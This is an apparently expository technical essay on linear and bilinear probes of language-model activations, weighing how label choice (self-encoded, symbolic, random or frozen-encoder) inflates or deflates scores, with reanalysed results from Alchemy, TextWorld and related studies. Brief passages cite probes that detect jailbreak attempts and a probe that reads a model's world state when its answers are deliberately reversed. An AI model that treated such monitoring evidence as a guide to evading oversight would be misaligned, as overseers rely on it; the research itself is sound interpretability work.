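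For a single beaker, then, the labels could be linearly independent, and self-encoded and one-hot labels could offer the same classifiers. Whether the labels are independent has to be measured. If their words were averaged without regard to context, the 24 single-colour labels would span only nine dimensions (four amounts plus six colours, minus one).

But the Alchemy probe uses one *W* for all seven beakers, which together have 1,470 labels. At least 702 of these label vectors must be weighted sums of the others, so the scores satisfy at least 702 constraints like the one in the four-label example. One-hot labels would need about 1.13 million weights, compared with about 590,000 in *W*. The probe can therefore represent fewer classifiers with self-encoded labels than with one-hot labels.

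That may help the probe more than it hinders it. The difference between two and three units of blue is probably much the same in the third beaker as in the fifth, so a probe that shares weights between beakers can learn about rare contents from common ones. A text game with 2,100 propositions also exceeds the limit. Label geometry could therefore have raised or lowered the 2021 probes' scores.

### Decoding labels without training examples

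The label vector of an unseen proposition determines everything about its classifier that training leaves open. If *e* is the proposition's label and *W* is the smallest matrix that produces the trained classifiers *A*, its weight vector is *Aᵀ*(*EEᵀ*)⁻¹*Ee*. This is a weighted sum of the trained weight vectors, with coefficients that depend only on the labels. If the new label is perpendicular to all the trained ones, its weight vector is zero.

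Researchers in zero-shot learning, where a model must recognise classes that have no training examples, use this property on purpose. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) scores an image against a class with the probe's bilinear form, replacing *h* with the image vector and *e* with the class's label vector. A model trained on some animals can then recognise others from their label vectors alone, if those vectors list attributes that the animals share.

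Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, describe such a model as two linear layers. The first layer is learned. The second layer's weights are the class descriptions, which are "not learned but are given by the environment". They also prove a bound on the error for new classes. When every new description is perpendicular to every trained one, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. They take this to mean that no transfer is possible.

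Their experiments also suggest that the number of trained labels matters. On a dataset with 20 training classes and 65 attributes, their basic method did worse than an older one that reached 18.12% accuracy. Romera-Paredes and Torr suspected there were too few classes for so many attributes. When they treated each training image's attribute list as a separate class, accuracy rose to 27.27%. The norm formula is consistent with their explanation, because 20 label vectors span at most 20 of the 65 dimensions, and the model learns nothing about the part of a new label that lies outside their span.

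Changing the penalty also changed their results when the labels stayed the same. On pictures of animals, with 40 classes for training and 10 for testing, a penalty on the size of the learned matrix alone gave 45.02%. This rose to 50.37% when they added two terms to control the size of the labels and the images after the matrix maps each into the other's space. The result of comparing label sources can therefore depend on how the researcher regularises the probe.

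The closest parallel to a probing experiment is a 2009 brain-scan study, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, in which Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues analysed scans of nine people thinking about 60 concrete nouns, such as "bear" and "truck". They trained a linear map, with a penalty on large weights, to predict a word's label vector from the scan. In each round they left two words out of training, applied the map to the scans for those words, and chose whichever of the two label vectors was nearer to the prediction, so guessing would be right half the time.

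The researchers ran this with two sets of labels. One described each word by how often it occurs with 5,000 frequent words in a large collection of web text. The other used people's answers to 218 questions, such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?". Mean accuracy was 69.7% with the first set and 80.9% with the second, and the second did better for all nine people.

The scans were the same, so the labels account for the gap of 11.2 points. Neither set of labels came from the scanned brains, so circularity from a shared source can't explain the gap. The researchers had chosen the questions to match psychologists' conjectures about how the brain encodes objects, and labels organised like the brain activity should be easier to predict from it. A self-encoded label might have the same advantage over a symbolic one if the network's vectors for sentences are organised like its vectors for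 situations. A label from any other encoder with a similar geometry might have it too.

Palatucci and colleagues also point out that when a label has close neighbours, a smaller error in the prediction is enough to select the wrong label. When the probe has to choose between similar labels, this can hurt its score more than sharing training examples helps.

Taking both vectors from the probed model doesn't guarantee a high score. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on facts about invented families, then fitted a bilinear probe for each relation, such as "husband". Both vectors came from the probed model, and the fitting penalized large matrices. The researchers fitted the probes on 125 families and tested them on 125 others.

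They compared two models with the same architecture. One could infer a fact such as "B is the father of C" from its reverse, "C is the son of B", and the other mostly could not. The probe's accuracy rose above 95% in the middle layers of the first model but stayed low in every layer of the second, often near one third. A probe would score one third if it recognised the family name and the relation but ignored which member of the family the question was about, so this baseline already allows for some easy matching between the two vectors. Both models supplied their own labels, but only one gave a high score. The comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the labels from that of the states, because both changed with the model.

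## How much of the score can word overlap and untrained geometry explain?

Self-encoded labels help a probe most directly when the label and the text contain the same words. In Alchemy, the same encoder processes "the third beaker has 2 blue" once within the text, to produce the state vector, and once alone, to produce a candidate label vector. If no instruction affects the beaker, that label is correct, and the probe can find it by matching words.

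Matching words doesn't require a trained encoder. Suppose each token has its own random vector of length 1, any two of these are perpendicular, and the encoder passes them on unchanged. The label "2 blue" shares all seven of its tokens with the description (the tokenizer splits "beaker" in two), while "3 blue" shares six. "2 blue" therefore gets the higher dot product even if *W* is the identity matrix. If an instruction then drains one unit, "2 blue" still gets the higher dot product, although it is now the wrong label.

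Li and colleagues raised the problem of overlap themselves and ran three controls that help to measure it. The results of these controls appear here as percentages, next to the main BART result.

| Method | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Initial state, unchanged | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
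| Probe on an encoder with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Probe on trained BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |

In Alchemy, the random encoder scores about as well as copying the initial state. Training the encoder adds 10.1 points for BART and 10.6 for T5, so a method that doesn't track state can get most of the 75% score.

Copying does not strictly inflate the score, because the state vector does contain "2 blue" and a probe with other labels could decode it too. Self-encoded labels may make the decoding easier. A single *W* close to the identity copies every amount and colour, including those rare in training, whereas a one-hot probe has to learn separate weights for each of the 1,470 labels.

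### Beakers that changed

The overall score hides how the probe does on the beakers where copying fails. Unchanged beakers make up 62.7% of the total, so the BART probe's error rates of 13.3% on these and 44.6% on changed ones recombine to the overall rate:

0.627 × 13.3% + 0.373 × 44.6% = 25.0%.

Of the probe's 75 points, about 54 came from unchanged beakers and 21 from changed ones. A method that always copied the label matching the description would get 63 points on the unchanged beakers and none on the changed ones, where that label is wrong. Copying therefore can't explain why the probe got 55% of the changed beakers right.

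A different shortcut can explain much of the score. Kim and Schuster note that an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals the final state, whatever the beaker held before. By their count, 24.9% of all beakers start with liquid and end up empty, or two thirds of those that change. They class these and the unchanged beakers as trivial, and the probe got 86.8% of them right. Its 3.1% accuracy on the remaining 12.4% of beakers contributes only about 0.4 of the 21 points.

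The probe's errors support the same conclusion. On beakers whose contents had changed, it got 55% right, predicted the initial contents for about 25% and wrongly predicted "empty" for about 20%. In effect, it predicted either "same as before" or "empty", and almost never identified a new amount or colour.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites this reanalysis as evidence against genuine entity tracking. That is fair, but the emptied beakers are still evidence against circularity. When a beaker described as "4 green" has been emptied, the correct answer is "empty", but word matching favours the wrong label. The encoder must somehow add the information that the beaker is now empty to the tokens that describe it. This information is specific to the right beaker, because when Li and colleagues read the state from another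 beaker's description, the probe barely beat the 32.4% for guessing the most frequent state.

Li and colleagues' swapping experiment supports this without using any label vectors. They took two texts, each describing the draining of a different beaker, and copied the encoded description of one drained beaker into the encoding of the other text. BART's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 57.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% for the two original encodings. Kim and Schuster object that every swapped beaker had been drained, so the experiment shows only that the word "drain" affected the description, not that the description encodes the beaker's contents in general. The probe's answers also suggest this limit.

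### What the text game adds

The random encoder is too weak a baseline in TextWorld. It scores 74.5%, while guessing each object's most frequent state scores 81.8%. A random encoder still gives different propositions different label vectors, so the probe could in principle have learned the most frequent answers from them. It evidently didn't learn all of those answers, perhaps because there are more propositions than dimensions.

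*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is stricter and counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats both guessing the most frequent answer and a classifier that sees only the text. It measures the probe's gain over the stronger of the two. In TextWorld, BART's gain over guessing the most frequent state is 13.4 points and T5's is 15.1. Kim and Schuster calculated that answering each proposition with its most common value in the training data scores 88.5%, a higher baseline that would reduce T5's gain to 8.4 points. They also note that some propositions are true in every game, such as that the chest drawer is in the bedroom.

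These baselines do much worse when every proposition has to be right at once. For all the properties in a situation, BART scored 94.5%, compared with 33.4% for guessing the most frequent state and 35.4% for the random encoder. For relations, BART scored 49.6%, and the baselines scored 24.8% and 21.9%, respectively. Frequent answers and untrained vectors therefore can't account for the result on properties.

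Word cues are harder to rule out. Li and colleagues argue that an action changes several propositions but shares words with at most one of them. "You close the chest" makes closed(chest) true and open(chest) false, but overlaps only with the first. About half of the actions share no words with any proposition. They conclude that word overlap cannot fully explain the scores.

That conclusion holds, but word overlap could still contribute a lot to the score. A bilinear probe can learn to give "the chest is open" a low score when the state vector carries traces of "close", so one word can settle both propositions. The random encoder is a poor test of this because the state vector averages only the mentions of "chest", and the word "close" has to reach those tokens through the encoder's layers. A trained encoder that only copied the nearest verb onto each object would do this far better than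 a random one, without tracking anything over several steps.

A control that uses only the words would help, and *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much such a control can reveal. Its stories come from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks in which people move between rooms and pick up or put down objects. After each sentence, a decoder predicts where each person is and who holds each object, then works out the objects' locations with a fixed rule. It also learns how likely each change is, given the current sentence. The decoder located objects with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B.

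Liu then replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the word vectors before any layer has processed them, and accuracy was 98.5%. These embeddings contain nothing about earlier sentences, so the decoder itself must have carried that information forward. When Liu removed the part of the decoder that links one sentence to the next, accuracy from the model's activations fell to 46.2%. The 2021 probe has no such part and couldn't have followed a story this way, but it could still have used word cues that the encoder had gathered at each mention.

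### Decoding from the wrong object

Li and colleagues decoded facts about one object from mentions of another to test whether an object's state is located at the words that mention it. They paired the objects at random and kept only those whose partner also appears in the text.

| Model | Right object, entity | Wrong object, entity | Right object, state | Wrong object, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
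| BART | 91.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 53.8 | 50.4 |

Reading from the wrong object lowers the score on the entity measure by between 1 and 3 points, and it doesn't lower BART's score on the state measure. If this were an ordinary control task, the probe's selectivity would be 2.4 points for BART and 1.4 for T5, which is very low.

This is possible because the label vector for "The chest is open" identifies the chest as the object in question, even when the state vector comes from the key. The state vector then has to supply only some general information about the game, which any token that carries a summary of the text can provide.

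The loss is more likely to be small because the encoder spreads information about the whole situation across many tokens than because the probe mostly ignores the state vector and relies on which propositions are usually true. Guessing the most frequent states gets under 2% of whole situations right on the full evaluation set, whereas the probe got about half of them right from the wrong objects. If the information is spread this way, the activations do contain the facts, but the claim that each object's state is local to its mentions has little support in TextWorld.

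Li and colleagues say only that state is "roughly" localized, to a degree that depends on the data and the model. Their Alchemy results are much better evidence for localization. The claim looks weaker still for newer models, because Tang and colleagues found that these models gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear.

### What a random encoder leaves out

Replacing the trained weights with random ones keeps the effect of shared words. The word "blue" starts with the same random vector in the story and in the label, so sentences that share many words still get similar vectors. In the example with perpendicular token vectors, two labels for the same beaker have cosine similarity 6/7 if they differ only in the amount, and 5/7 if they differ in amount and colour.

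*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports this effect in larger models. Its method searches individual dimensions of a network for interpretable features. It scored 0.801 on trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on the same architecture with random weights, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the random network's above-chance score to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

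However, a random encoder does not capture similarities of meaning, so "locked" is no closer to "closed" than to "edible". In a pretrained encoder it probably is closer, and a probe with a penalty on *W* will then favour similar classifiers for "locked" and "closed". Trained BART's 10-point advantage over the random encoder in Alchemy may therefore come partly from better label vectors as well as better state vectors. The random-weight control estimates how much shared words can contribute to the score, but it does not limit how much pretrained similarities could add.

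An intermediate control would keep the pretrained word vectors and randomise everything above them. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested sentence encoders built this way, training only a classifier on top. One encoder multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, and two others were random recurrent networks, which read the words in order. Over ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence implies another, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below the trained encoder InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, another trained encoder, which used older word vectors.

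The random encoders were good at tasks that depend on individual words. The random matrix identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for InferSent. But at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the random matrix scored 49.8%, no better than guessing, while SkipThought scored 69.4%.

The same control in Alchemy would give both the descriptions and the labels pretrained vectors for "2", "3" and "blue", but no trained layers to apply the effect of "drain" to the right beaker. If the probe scored well above 64.9% under this control, some of the gain from training would come from word meanings alone. Li and colleagues randomised the whole transformer, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from word meanings and how much from the trained layers.

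### When all the vectors point roughly the same way

Trained language models often produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone. These vectors share a large common component, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. Whether this inflates scores depends on how the label vector is used.

Write each label vector as *e* = *m* + *d*, where *m* is the component that all labels share and *d* is what distinguishes this one. Its score is then

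*eᵀWh* = *mᵀWh* + *dᵀWh*.

When the labels are targets, as in Alchemy, the first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. It also cancels in the usual training gradient, which depends only on differences between candidates. Two labels with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can therefore be as easy to separate as two with a similarity of 0, if the differences *d* are equally large relative to the noise.

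When the labels are queries, as in TextWorld, the common term raises or lowers every proposition's score together. If *m* is three times as long as *d* and the *d* components are perpendicular, the labels have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A training step on "the door is locked" then changes the score of "the apple is eaten" 90% as much. This helps the probe learn that most propositions are false but makes unrelated propositions harder to tell apart, so a narrow cone can also lower the probe's score.

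A component shared by all the state vectors is more worrying. If *h* = *c* + *g*, with *c* the same in every story, the term *eᵀWc* depends only on the label. The probe can use this term to store how often each proposition is true, which is the information the 81.8% baseline uses. Subtracting the average state vector before training mostly prevents this.

### The same controls in recent probing work

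More recent studies often run several controls on one probe, which lets readers see what each control detects. Most of these studies use symbolic labels, so they measure the effects of words and architecture without any self-encoding.

Shuffling the training labels almost always brings the score down to chance. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a language model for ten emotions and got 10.6% with shuffled labels, where chance is 10%. That score is easy to beat, because a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new texts.

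Classifiers that use only the text are harder to beat. In the same study, a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6% and a probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5%. The best probe on a later layer reached 63.6%, 9 points more than word counts alone.

How well word counts alone predict a label depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with scores of 0.90 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but did less well on sentiment. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-based classifier was significantly worse than the probe at spotting high-stakes conversations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probed five models for judgments such as whether a person acted intentionally. It reports that the probes beat word counts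 at most layers in the three larger models, but does not report this for the two smaller ones.

Of the three controls, only random weights can show what the architecture contributes without training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a large vector to the activations of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence from the last token. The text itself held no clue. On the released base version of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 99.1% of the time. On the untrained network, it was right 37.2% of the time with correct labels and 11.3% with shuffled labels, close to the chance rate of one in nine. An architecture can evidently carry information between distant tokens before it has learned anything. This may be how the random encoder in Alchemy scored slightly higher than copying, though the vectors here were four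 times as long as a typical activation and a single word has a much smaller effect.

Training sometimes makes almost no difference to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules for drug-likeness, and reported scores of 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what it had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparison with randomised weights as a standard test for interpretability methods, and calls passing it "a low bar".

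### Two models with the same overlap

The 2025 experiment on invented families shows how to measure the effect of shared words and then look for effects they don't explain. Kim and colleagues took both vectors for their bilinear probe from the last token of each person's name. Family members share a last name, so their two tokens are identical.

Word overlap explains the baseline of one third, because recognising the family name and the relation narrows 1,250 people to three candidates. But the names were equally informative in both models, so word overlap cannot explain why the probe rose above 95% in one and stayed near the baseline in the other.

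The researchers also tested the learned matrices on relations they had not been fitted to. If *M* scores whether one person is the husband of another, its transpose should work for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should give one for "father". Both methods worked in the middle layers of the better model but in no layer of the other.

The probe's accuracy also predicted how well a model updated related facts after an edit. The researchers changed who someone's husband was and checked whether the model also changed facts such as who the children's father was. Across the trained models, the best probe accuracy correlated closely with the success of these updates (R² = 0.939). A score that came only from matching surnames would have been about the same in every model and could not have predicted which ones would update correctly.

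## What happens when the labels are symbolic?

Li and colleagues compared symbolic labels with self-encoded ones in a single experiment. They kept BART and the Alchemy beakers but replaced the label sentences with lists of features. The probe's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 45.7% on individual beakers and from 7.55% to 0.71% on whole situations. Keeping the self-encoded labels but switching to a synthetic dataset with templated instructions changed beaker accuracy by less than half as much, from 75.0% to 88.2%.

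Each feature list starts with one entry per beaker, which is 1 for the beaker in question and 0 for the rest, followed by one entry per colour, which gives the number of units of that colour. With two beakers and the colours green, red and brown, "the second beaker has 3 red" becomes [0, 1, 0, 3, 0]. This list is too short for a dot product with a vector of 768 entries, so the researchers added a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that turns each list into a vector of the right length, and trained it together with the probe.

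Li and colleagues conclude that how a probe embeds its propositions matters. In their interpretation, BART's activations are related linearly to BART's own vectors for the sentences, but nonlinearly to the features a person would use to describe a beaker.

### Nonlinear or badly fitted?

Part of that conclusion follows from how the list records amounts, whatever BART does. Suppose there were no perceptron and the probe compared the lists directly with a linear function of the state vector. The score for *v* units of red would be *v* times some number, plus a constant. It would rise or fall steadily with *v*, so an empty beaker or one with four units would always score highest. The probe could never predict "two red", even if BART stored the amount perfectly. A list with a separate entry for each amount would not have this problem.

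The perceptron removes the limit if it is large enough, because it can then turn each list into any vector, including the one BART produces for the matching sentence. With those vectors, the probe would score 75.0%. So the perceptron could in principle have produced good label vectors, but it didn't learn to do so in training.

The score is also 17 points below the 62.7% that comes from assuming nothing changes. The state vector averages the words that give the beaker's initial contents, and with self-encoded labels the probe got 86.7% of unchanged beakers right. With feature lists, it evidently failed to recover information that was in its input. Poor fitting would explain this. A *W* close to the identity matrix is enough to copy the initial state when labels are sentences, but with feature lists the perceptron and *W* have to learn a common code for every amount and colour from 3,657 training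 examples. If training accuracy was also low, the optimisation failed, and if it was high, the probe had memorised its examples.

Li and colleagues' reading could still be right. The features may have been hard to learn because BART organises a beaker's contents in a way that has no simple relation to a list of amounts. If so, the easy mapping from BART's vector for a beaker in a story to its vector for a sentence about that beaker would be a real finding about BART.

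The experiment doesn't show which reading is right because it changed two things at once. The self-encoded labels came from BART and stayed fixed, whereas the feature labels came from a person and changed during training. Two more runs would separate the effects. One would pass BART's sentence vectors through the same trainable perceptron. If the score dropped to about 45% too, the perceptron would be the cause. The other would give every beaker state a fixed random vector as its label. For any one beaker, these vectors allow the same classifiers as BART's, because all sets of linearly independent labels do. Without these runs, the gap of 29.3 points is a poor estimate of inflation.

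### Random codes for words

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed random vectors as labels, though on a different task. Each of 2,996 words and numbers gets a random code of 4,096 entries, each either +1 or −1. Any two codes agree in about half their entries, so their cosine similarity is close to zero, even for related words such as "krone" and "peso".

The researchers combine these codes with two operations. Binding multiplies two codes entry by entry and links one word to another. Bundling adds several codes entry by entry and keeps only the sign of each sum. For the analogy "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", the probe's target is

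*y* = sign(denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso),

where ⊙ is binding. The language model sees the text only up to "Mexico:", so "peso" is missing. The probe takes the model's activations at the final colon and predicts *y*.

To find out what goes with Mexico, the researchers multiply the prediction by the code for "mexico". Every entry of a code is 1 when squared, so the two copies of "mexico" cancel. Leaving out the sign step, which adds some noise, the result is

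mexico ⊙ (denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso) = peso + (mexico ⊙ denmark ⊙ krone).

The term in brackets on the right resembles no word's code, so the closest match in the list is "peso".

For Llama 3.1 8B, the best of six models, the predicted and correct codes had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and agreed in 94% of entries. With randomly permuted activations, the figures were 0.50 and 75%. The sign step can explain why this baseline seems high for random codes. When two codes of +1 and −1 are added, half the sums are zero. If these zeros become −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1, and a probe that always predicts −1 gets exactly 75% and 0.50. Bronzini and colleagues found that the baseline's predictions were indeed nearly constant and close to −1. Under the same assumption, a probe with information about only one of the two word pairs could not exceed 75% either, so a score of 94%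 requires information about both.

The researchers then rephrased the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and checked whether the probe's top answer was the missing word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the probe and for the model's own next-word prediction.

| Model | Model's first guess | Model's top five | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 54.8 | 69.2 |
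| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 54.6 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 75.3 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 50.1 | 86.6 |

Random codes contain nothing from the language model, so self-encoding can't have inflated these scores. They may still be too high, because the rephrased analogies use the same word pairs as the training texts. A probe that detects "Mexico" in the activations, and has learned in training that Mexico goes with peso, can give the right answer whether or not the language model has retrieved "peso". The probe is a neural network with at least 55 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the 2021 Alchemy probe, so it is large enough to learn many such pairs.

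Bronzini and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Scout represents the missing word but has trouble with the format, because its top prediction was a blank space 76% of the time. Even when the word was not among the model's top five predictions, the probe recovered it together with its partner in 70% of cases. The model may have encoded the word without producing it, or the probe may have memorised the pairs.

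Their two controls don't distinguish these explanations. The Llama 3.1 probe found the missing word 8.0% of the time with permuted activations and 9.9% of the time when queried with unrelated words. A probe that had memorised every pair would also fail both tests, because neither includes the right cue. Leaving "Mexico:peso" out of training while keeping both words in other pairs would be more informative. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how well their precautions separate decoding from what the probe has learned.

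Some evidence suggests that the probe does more than simple lookup. "Australia" appears with "Canberra", "English" and "Australian" in different analogies, so the probe also has to identify the relation from the first pair. It gave a word from a different relation in only about 2% of cases. But the relation is visible in the text, so this shows only that the probe uses the context.

### One class for each box

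Tang and colleagues used class indices, the plainest symbolic labels. Their texts describe objects in seven boxes and end with the start of a question, such as "Box 1 contains the". They wanted to know whether a language model updates its information about all the boxes as it reads, or gathers information about one box when the question names it. If it updates them all, the activation at the last word should reveal where every object is. Otherwise, it should reveal only what is in Box 1.

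In one of their examples, the text puts a watch in Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves an apple from Box 0 to Box 1, which already holds a peach. The researchers trained three sets of 100 probes, with one probe per object in each set. The correct answers for this text are:

- For location, the peach, watch and apple probes should answer "Box 1", five other probes should each name one of the remaining boxes, and 92 should answer "not present".
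- For the contents of the box in question, the peach, watch and apple probes should answer "true" and the other 97 "false".
- For whether the text mentions the object, nine probes should answer "true", including the one for the jar.

A probe could score 92% on location here by always answering "not present", so Tang and colleagues also report accuracy on mentioned objects alone. On that measure, the location probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3, against a chance level of about 0.12, while the probes for the contents of the box in question reached nearly 0.9. The "mention" probes also did well, so the activation records which objects occur in the text, but apparently not which box each is in. Tang and colleagues also probed the other words of the question and the full stop before it, with worse results.

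All the probes have class indices as labels, so label geometry can't explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.9. Having too few examples can't fully explain it either. Each object has a separate location probe, so what one learns about apples in Box 3 doesn't help the probe for peaches, and any one object is rarely in any one box. But the successful probes had the same shortage, because the dataset asks about each of the seven boxes, and an object is in the box in question about as rarely as it is in Box 3. Symbolic labels could still have made the location score too low, since a probe that shares weights across objects might find locations that 100 separate probes miss.

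Tang and colleagues also trained 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box, to choose among "does not exist", "exists" and "removed". In a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", these probes could detect the removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. They then erased the directions the probes relied on and let CodeLlama-13B continue the text. Erasing them at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, but erasing them at the box number did not.

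They concluded that the model marks an object as removed regardless of its box, and tested this with a misleading instruction. If the hat is in Box 3, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B nevertheless left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of tests, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the hat to Box 3 in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. The probes decoded the signal at the box number well, with labels that cannot cause inflation, but the model did not seem to use that signal for removals, which is a reason for caution about probing in general.

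### Propositions built from classes

Training a separate probe for every proposition soon becomes impractical. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoid this by decoding single words, then working out which belong together. From "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," their method recovers LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). They applied it to Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, using texts that give two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods.

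The first step uses linear classifiers for names, countries, occupations and foods, each with 14 to 60 possible values. The vector for "Laos" is the average activation for texts that mention Laos, minus the average over all countries. The classifier picks the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the activation, or none if every dot product is below a threshold. These vectors come from the probed model, but the labels are still symbolic. Like the weights of any linear probe, the vector for "Laos" depends on training texts with known answers, and the researchers don't encode a label sentence.

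The second step scores how strongly two activations from the same text belong together. The score is bilinear, like *eᵀWh*, but both vectors come from the text and there is no label vector. Feng and colleagues derive the matrix from the model's behaviour:

1. They take a text about two people and shift the activations of the names and countries until the model can no longer tell who lives where. It then gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
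2. They push the activation of "Alice" in a direction *x* and that of "Laos" in a direction *y*, and push "Bob" and "Peru" the opposite way.
3. They ask where each person lives and record *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the right answer.
4. They compute how *F* changes when *x* and *y* vary together, which is a matrix of second derivatives. From this they keep the 50 strongest dimensions out of 5,120.

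Finally, the method attaches each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest score. With 50 names and 50 countries, 100 class vectors would cover 2,500 propositions, including pairs that never occur together in training.

Feng and colleagues trained the classifiers on templated English and tested them on new templated texts, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the results with the model's answers to direct questions. In the table, exact match is the percentage of texts with all six propositions right and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct sets, divided by the number in either.

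| Text | Probe, exact match | Questions, exact match | Probe, Jaccard | Questions, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Story | 55 | 93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In one control, the researchers kept the class labels and replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones. On templated texts, exact match fell from 97% to zero and the Jaccard index from 0.99 to 0.33. A method that finds every word but attaches half of them to the wrong person would also score 0.33, because the predicted and correct sets would share three propositions out of nine. The classifiers can identify the words by themselves, but the links between the words have to come from the activations.

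The decoded facts can also differ from the model's answers. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers matched the templated text in only 7% of cases, while the probe still scored 98%.

The method's score doesn't clearly separate a third person's activations from the second person's. A later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), uses a learned projection to predict a person's number in the text, for instance 1 for a nurse and 2 for a CEO. It reports a notable improvement over Feng and colleagues' method on texts that contradict gender stereotypes.

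### What a fixed list leaves out

Symbolic labels restrict a probe to propositions listed in advance. Tang and colleagues would need a new probe and new training data to add a 101st object. Bronzini and colleagues write that their probe can't extract a concept it has never encountered. Feng and colleagues' method can combine a known name with a known country in a new way, but it can't add a country.

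In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers this a serious limitation. He wants a running log of what an AI system believes and wants, including things nobody thought to look for. He argues that standard probes can't provide one because each proposition needs its own probe and researchers must already know when the proposition is true. He finds Feng and colleagues' use of structure suggestive but still "far from open-ended". His objection about separate probes doesn't apply to the 2021 experiment, which he discusses under the same heading, because it uses one classifier for all propositions. That classifier can score any sentence that BART can encode, but its score for an unfamiliar sentence may not be sensible.

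Class indices and random codes also discard degrees of similarity. "Two red" is as far from "three red" as from "four green", so the probe can't use examples of one to learn about the other. Binding has the same effect on pairs, so the code for Mexico and peso is nearly perpendicular to the code for Chile and peso, even though the pairs share a word. A linear probe with these labels would transfer almost nothing from one pair to the other, so any transfer in Bronzini and colleagues' experiment has to come from their much larger network. The lack of similarity prevents one kind of inflation, but it can also make a probe miss facts that the activations contain.

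Feature lists preserve some similarities, but a person chooses which ones. Li and colleagues' list puts two units of red midway between one and three, and BART may not represent amounts that way. The labels for Tang and colleagues' 700 probes had a similar mismatch with the model. They described removing an object from a particular box, such as the jar from Box 2, but the model seems to have represented only that the jar was gone. The probes' accuracy did not reveal this difference, and the researchers found it only by changing the activations and observing what the model wrote.

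## What happens when the labels come from a separate frozen encoder?

A separate encoder can turn any sentence into a vector, so researchers don't have to list the propositions in advance, which is the main restriction of symbolic labels. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Because the encoder is not the network being probed, it also seems to avoid the circularity of self-encoded labels.

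The method has three steps:

1. Researchers pass the target text, such as "the door is locked", through the separate encoder to get a label vector *e*.
2. They train a linear map *W* so that *Wh*, computed from the probed model's state vector *h*, comes close to *e*.
3. For a new state vector, they either look up the candidate text whose label vector is closest to *Wh*, or give *Wh* to a decoder that writes text.

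Choosing the closest candidate by cosine similarity gives the same answer as choosing the one with the highest bilinear score *eᵀWh* when every label embedding *e* is scaled to length 1. The geometry of the label embeddings can therefore help or hurt this method, as it can any bilinear probe.

### SONAR as a label space

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) describe an encoder that turns a sentence in any of 200 languages into a single vector, and a decoder that writes a sentence from that vector alone. They started from an existing translation model and trained it mainly to translate through the single vector.

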